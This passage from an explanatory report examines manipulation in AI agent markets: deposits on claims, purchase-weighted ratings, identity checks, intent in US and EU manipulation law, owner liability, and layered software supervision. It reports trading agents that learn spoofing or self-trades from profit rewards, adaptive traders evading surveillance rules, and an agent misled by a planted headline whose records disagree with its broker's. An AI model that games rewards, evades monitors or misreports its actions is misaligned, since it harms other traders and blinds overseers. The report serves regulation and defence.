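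Somebody has to provide the extra orders, though, and a market maker who loses money to better-informed traders will widen the gap between her bids and offers. An exchange that wants her to keep the gap narrow may have to pay her, and then it has to make sure she can't fake what it pays for.

### Deposits on claims

Orders and trades put money at risk, but a seller's description of its goods doesn't, unless the market requires a deposit. Suppose a seller gains G by making a false claim. It deposits D and loses this if somebody successfully challenges the claim, which happens with probability p. Lying doesn't pay if

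pD > G

If a false signal gains $2 and has a 25% chance of being successfully challenged, the deposit has to exceed $8 for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. False sales fell in the simulated marketplace described earlier when sellers could offer deposits.

Honest sellers may lose deposits too, because judges make mistakes. If an honest claim fails with probability e, the condition becomes (p − e)D > G. If p is 30% and e is 5%, the deposit must still exceed $8, and an honest seller now loses an average of about 40 cents per sale. The seller also can't use the deposit until the challenge period ends. This is a small problem for a large company but could keep out a new seller with little capital.

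Deposits work less well against false transactions, because the "customer" is the seller and won't complain. The market could have sellers deposit money on the claim that their buyers are independent and let anybody challenge it. It would need to keep part of the deposit, because otherwise a seller who feared discovery could challenge itself from another account and get all the money back. But if the market keeps half of an $8 deposit, a challenger can earn at most $4, and tracing the owners of two accounts probably costs more than that. One large deposit covering all of a seller's sales would make an investigation more worthwhile.

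### Ratings from customers who paid

Nearly all ratings on the ERC-8004 registries came with no evidence of a purchase. A market can make false ratings costly by weighting each rating according to what the reviewer gave up.

Suppose an agent's ratings from 100 real customers average 60 out of 100. Its owner opens 100 accounts and uses each to give the agent a rating of 100. If the platform takes a plain average, the agent's score rises to 80, and at a quarter of a cent per rating, this costs the owner 25 cents. Now suppose the platform weights each rating in proportion to the platform fees that the reviewer paid on purchases from the agent and never got back. If the real customers paid 50 cents each, or $50 in total, the owner also has to pay $50 in fees to reach 80.

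The owner might still think $50 is a good price. A rival could spend the same amount on ratings of zero and lower the score to 30. Honest customers who buy little also have little influence, even if they know the agent well.

A market may give extra weight to the number of different customers, as Virtuals planned to do in its reward scores. Suppose the weight of a customer's rating is the square root of the fees that customer paid. One customer who paid $100 has a weight of 10, while 100 customers who paid $1 each have a combined weight of 100. This keeps one large customer from outweighing many small ones, but a faker with $100 can also get a weight of 100 by opening 100 accounts and paying $1 from each.

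This is the same problem that splitting creates for benchmarks. If large payments count for less per dollar, people split them, and if they count for more, people combine small payments into large ones. Only weighting payments in proportion to their amount avoids both, but it gives the most influence to whoever spends the most. A market that favours distinct customers must make each identity costly or check who is behind it, so that one buyer can't pose as many.

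### Open entry or verified identity

Knowing who owns each account would strengthen most of these measures. An exchange could block trades between accounts with the same owner, enforce limits on contracts per person and cap the weight of each person's trades in a benchmark. A shop could accept only one rating from each customer. Without that knowledge, a market has to rely on measures that still work when people can open extra accounts at no cost, such as fees that nobody gets back, proportional weights and batch auctions.

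But fees reduce liquidity. A market maker who pays 1% on each purchase and each sale has to set her offer at least 2% above her bid to break even. The fee discourages wash trades but makes the market thinner, and Gu and colleagues found spoofing most profitable in thin markets. Exempting market makers would help, but it would give fakers a reason to register as market makers. Hiding part of the book can also reduce liquidity if market makers need the hidden prices to quote confidently.

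Proposals for agent markets differ sharply on how to handle identity. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a global market open to any agent, where each agent has its own wallet and an identity "independent of any human operator". Agents would earn trust through a verifiable blockchain record of their past performance. Such a record can prove that somebody paid an agent 1,000 times, but not that the payers were independent of it. If identities aren't linked to owners, other traders will find it very difficult to tell whether the agent and its payers have the same owner.

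Tomašev and colleagues want people to design agent markets deliberately. They suggest basing trust on verifiable credentials, which are statements that others can check, and argue that safeguards must be in place beforehand because agents act too quickly for people to supervise each decision. To prevent false signals, a credential would need to identify the owner and not just the agent, since one person can run a thousand agents. An issuer could confirm that two agents have different owners without publishing anyone's name, but everyone would have to trust the issuer, and people it refused would be shut out.

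Tomašev and colleagues also propose partly separating agent markets from the rest of the economy, mainly to stop a crash from spreading. This could perhaps be done with a special currency and controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. The controls would also make it harder for an agent that fakes signals to exchange its rewards for ordinary money, though they would delay honest agents' earnings too. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, and point out that no single company or government can decide how separate the markets stay.

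A market could also compromise by letting anybody trade but counting only trades between verified, separate owners in its public volume, ratings and benchmarks. Unverified agents' fake trades would then have no effect on these figures. But their honest trades wouldn't count either, so a good new seller without a credential would look the same as one with no customers.

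## Law and surveillance when no person intended the manipulation

Manipulation law often depends on the trader's intent, unlike a trading fee, which is the same regardless of intent. Lawmakers also wrote most of that law with human traders in mind. If an owner tells a program only to maximise profit, and the program learns by itself to place misleading orders, perhaps nobody intended to mislead.

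### Intent in US law

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 prohibits spoofing in US futures markets and defines it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". A trader who means to trade and then changes her mind is not spoofing. The CFTC added in 2013 guidance that reckless conduct, which roughly means ignoring an obvious risk, is not spoofing either. If a colleague warns a developer that her learning trader might pick up spoofing and she releases it untested, she may well be reckless, but under the guidance she hasn't spoofed.

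Other US rules require different levels of intent. Dodd-Frank prohibits "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading in the closing period, and a separate CFTC rule covers deceptive schemes even if they are only reckless. For the older offence of price manipulation, the CFTC has to show that the trader could influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that the trader caused the artificial price and specifically intended to do so. Carelessly releasing an agent could therefore break one rule and not another.

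Purpose also matters for wash trades, which US securities law prohibits when someone makes them to create a false or misleading appearance of active trading. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, generally treats unintentional self-trades as genuine, but it requires brokers to have procedures for reviewing and preventing a pattern of self-trades from a single algorithm or related ones. If Sonnet's self-trades in the simulator were accidents, they would probably not be wash trades under these rules, but a broker that let them continue could still violate FINRA's requirement.

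### How a learning program might escape

Courts have so far looked for intent in the people behind a program. In 2015, a US jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing with software, after his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that worked like a decoy. Jitesh Thakkar's company wrote a program for another spoofer, Navinder Sarao. In 2019, a judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, and prosecutors dropped the other charges after the jury could not agree on them. Sarao had at least ordered the program's features, whereas no one orders the spoofing that a trading agent learns from its reward.

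The legal scholars Michael Barr and Gabriel Rauterberg and the computer scientists Megan Shearer and Michael Wellman have argued that learning algorithms may escape manipulation law. Three of them worked on the benchmark simulations described earlier. The argument needs four premises:

1. The main offences require somebody to have intended the false signal or the cancellation.
2. A program has no intent that a court would recognise.
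3. The developer and the owner may not have intended the scheme either, because they asked only for profit and didn't know what the program had learned.
4. A company's intent comes from the people who act for it, so if none of them intended the scheme, the company didn't either.

If all four are true, orders that would be a crime when a person plans them could be lawful when a program learns them.

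The first premise is only partly true, since some US rules cover recklessness. The third may stop being true as the program runs. If a compliance officer shows the owner what her program is doing, and she leaves it running because it makes money, she can hardly say that she didn't know. A rule based purely on intent therefore makes an owner safer if nobody checks what her program does.

A court could also reject the second premise and infer intent from how the program works. For example, if the program places a large bid only when it would lose money if the bid traded, one could reasonably say that it bids in order to cancel. But the spoofing market maker in Cartea and colleagues' model sometimes wants her large order to trade, so the US definition fits poorly even if the court treats the program like a person.

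A Singapore court faced a related question in 2019, in a contract dispute over automated cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the market price. It looked at what the programmer had known, because the programs did only what he had programmed them to do and had "no mind of their own". That reasoning is little help when the program learned the strategy itself.

### Duties to supervise and test

Legislators can require firms to check what their algorithms do, which removes the advantage of not knowing. EU rules require investment firms to test their trading algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time, keep records and run automated surveillance for signs of manipulation. In the United States, the CFTC requires the firms it registers to supervise trading diligently, and the futures exchange operator CME prohibits orders placed with reckless disregard for their effect on orderly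 trading.

Regulators can enforce such duties without proving that anyone meant harm. In 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls. A regulator could take the same approach to a firm whose trading agent learned to spoof. It would have to show that the firm's tests or monitoring were inadequate, which is probably easier than showing what the firm intended.

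These duties weaken Barr and colleagues' conclusion most for banks and brokers. An individual running an LLM agent on a cryptocurrency exchange from home may not be subject to any of them. Tests can also miss behaviour that a program learns later. Byrd's training remedies, for instance, discourage only the patterns that his recogniser can detect.

### Making the owner pay

A stricter approach would make anyone who deploys a trading program pay for the harm it does, regardless of what they intended or how carefully they tested it. Suppose a trading agent that learns has a 10% chance of discovering a scheme that earns its owner $1 million and costs other traders $5 million. The owner can reduce that chance to 2% by spending $200,000 on tests.

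If she must pay for the others' losses, the scheme costs her $4 million overall. The tests then save her an average of 8% of that, or $320,000, so they are worth buying. If she only has to hand back her profit, the scheme leaves her no worse off, so the tests save her nothing. The difference would be larger in Byrd's simulated market, where the learner earned only a small fraction of what others lost.

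Losses are hard to measure because, as SEBI's calculations for Jane Street showed, it is hard to tell how far one firm's trades moved a price. An owner who tested her agent carefully might also face a bill large enough to bankrupt her, and small developers might stay out of the market.

Several parties may be responsible for one agent, since one company trains the language model, another builds the trading software, and a third uses it. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, holds the trading firm fully responsible even for algorithms it gets from others. Investigators can therefore pursue that firm. But the survey also points out that vendors update the models they host, so the firm may be trading with a different version from the one it tested.

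### Tests based on effects

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies less on intent. An order or trade counts as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or if it secures an abnormal or artificial price. The rule against spreading false information does depend on what the person knew, but it also covers someone who ought to have known the information was false. An owner who lets a trading program post on social media, as Byrd's did, might fall under that rule without having read the posts.

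Intent does matter in criminal law, because the EU's matching directive requires member states to treat serious manipulation as a crime only when it is intentional. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* proposes replacing the intent-based assessment with a new legal definition and test, because the need to prove a mental state makes it hard to assign liability for what an autonomous system does. That change would probably matter most in criminal cases.

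A test based on effects can catch honest traders. Suppose a market maker has bids for 10,000 shares in the book when bad news arrives. She cancels them all and sells the 1,000 shares she holds. Someone who bought a moment earlier because the book looked full of buyers loses money, just as if the market maker had been spoofing. The regulation's list of warning signs includes orders that change the visible order book and are cancelled before they trade, which describes much of ordinary market making.

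The regulation has a narrow exception. The trader must show that she had a legitimate reason and that what she did conforms with a practice the national regulator has accepted. Regulators have accepted few such practices, mostly arrangements in which a company pays a broker to keep its shares liquid. Our market maker would do better to argue that her bids never gave a false signal, since she was willing to trade when she posted them, but that argument depends on what she intended.

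An investigator could test a trading program for manipulation without having to establish intent, by checking whether it would place the same order if nobody could see it. She could run the program in a simulator where its orders can trade but stay hidden from other traders. An honest market maker's program should still bid, because it earns money when its bids trade. A program whose bids were useful only for their effect on other traders would gain nothing from placing them. The test is imperfect because honest traders also display orders to attract someone to trade with, and because the simulator would have to resemble the real market.

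### What investigators need to see

A list of completed trades can't reveal spoofing, because the false orders never trade. Investigators also need other records, which are spread across different organisations.

| Record | What it can help show |
|---|---|
| Every order, change and cancellation, with exact times | Whether large orders disappeared around a smaller trade on the other side |
| Who owns each account | Whether the two sides of a trade were really one party |
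| Positions in linked contracts | Whether a loss in one market paid for a gain in another |
| The agent's instructions or reward, and the model version | What somebody asked it to do |
| The news, prices and stored notes it used | What it was responding to |

Exchanges have the first kind of record, and brokers usually know their own customers. The US keeps a central database of orders for listed shares and options, but in February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to send it individual customers' names and addresses, because of concerns about data security. On public blockchains, investigators have to infer ownership from payments, as in the studies of agent payments.

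The last two kinds of record usually exist only if the agent's owner kept them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* gives an invented example. On day 1, an agent's news feed carries an altered headline saying that analysts have upgraded the chip company Nvidia, and the agent stores a note that the company's outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and 1,000 on day 5, explaining that the upgrade should raise the price. The explanation sounds reasonable, but the original feed contains no such headline, and the broker's statement shows 2,800 shares where the agent's records show 3,000.

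The survey therefore ranks an agent's own explanation as the weakest evidence and records from exchanges, brokers and blockchains as the strongest. An investigator could also rerun the day 5 decision without the headline to see whether the agent still buys. But an agent may decide differently each time on the same inputs, so she would need to run the test many times.

Groups of agents are even harder to investigate. On one benchmark cited in the survey, the best method identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of runs, but found the decisive step in only 14.2%. None of the studies in the survey recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single trading decision.

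A reinforcement-learning trader may leave investigators even less to read, because it has no written instructions. Its owner would have to keep the reward formula, the training data and earlier versions of the program so that investigators could check when a pattern first appeared and whether anyone had deliberately rewarded it.

### Why most alerts are false

Surveillance software searches order records for suspicious patterns and alerts a person when it finds one. Even accurate software produces mostly false alerts if manipulation is rare. Suppose it checks a million sequences of orders, of which 100 are spoofing. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or 9,999 sequences, fewer than one in a hundred of its alerts is correct.

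Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would still leave about 1,000 false alerts alongside the 90 real ones. Many of the false alerts would probably come from honest market makers, because they cancel orders so often. Staff who have dismissed a hundred alerts in a row may dismiss the next one too, which could partly explain why banks sometimes miss obvious schemes. Raising the alert threshold gives staff fewer alerts to review, but more manipulation goes undetected.

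Adaptive traders can also come to avoid fixed rules. A firm therefore can't assume that a fall in alerts means a fall in manipulation.

### Programs that supervise programs

Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose that software, some of it made up of AI agents, should do much of the supervision. They consider a single check before release inadequate for models that keep learning, and suggest four layers:

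- A module beside each trading model checks what it does and can restrict or stop it within milliseconds.
- The firm combines reports from all its models and applies its own limits.
- The regulator runs agents that look for patterns across firms.
- Independent auditors run separate checks.

The main example is spoofing. A recogniser like the one Byrd trained would monitor each trading program and influence what it learns. A broader version would combine orders from the whole firm to catch schemes that several programs carry out together. The regulator's version would look across firms for signs of manipulation, including unusual volatility, and alert a person to investigate.

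The paper's abstract says this case study shows the layers containing harmful behaviour in real time, but Kurshan and colleagues didn't build or test the system. They took detectors from earlier simulations and explained where each would fit. It remains unclear how many false alerts four layers would produce, or who would decide when two layers gave conflicting results.

To protect firms' secrets, the plan would also give the regulator's agents anonymous, aggregated records. These may be enough to detect that many firms are selling at once, but detecting spoofing requires the sequence of individual events, and detecting schemes that use several accounts requires linking those accounts. The regulator would need at least a consistent code for each owner across firms, and access to individual orders when something looked wrong.

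Kurshan and colleagues want different suppliers and designs in each layer, so that one fault or attack can't disable all the supervising programs. They also keep people involved where the law requires it or the risk is high. A firm would still run the first two layers itself, even though it profits from the trader those layers are supposed to stop.

### What regulators have said since 2025

The Bank of England has been among the most outspoken authorities, though its published warnings focus on financial stability. Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech called *Principals and Agents* on 11 November 2026. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall thinks autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

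The tone was less worried a year earlier. In October 2025, Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). But in a May 2024 speech, he had raised the possibility that neural networks could learn the value of actively amplifying a shock, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2024). He wanted firms to test such algorithms alongside other agents and train them to behave consistently with regulations.

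Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June 2026 that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," as quoted in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. The Hong Kong report *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (信報財經新聞, 2026) adds that she wants a human to answer for each model. The Bank, Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements are studying herding among agents, including whether circuit breakers or emergency switches could limit or halt trading when models malfunction. Such controls could contain a crash, but they would do little to stop unnoticed spoofing that earns a small, steady profit.

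US authorities have mostly applied existing rules. CFTC staff reminded firms in December 2024 that their obligations stay the same when they use AI. FINRA came closer to addressing learned manipulation in its December 2025 oversight report, where it warned that an agent with a badly designed reward could make decisions that harm investors or markets. US banking regulators issued new guidance on managing model risk in April 2026, but it excludes agentic AI, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, which also reports that ESMA has extended its expectations on governance and explainability to AI in algorithmic trading. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, published a consultation report on AI in capital markets in March 2025, but the report set no binding rules.

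As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have brought a public case over manipulation that an agent learned unaided. This is weak evidence that such manipulation hasn't happened. Even the case against Athena took years, despite the firm's revealing emails. A regulator might also treat learned manipulation as a failure of supervision, as the SEC did with Knight's faulty software, or never find out that the program had learned the strategy itself.
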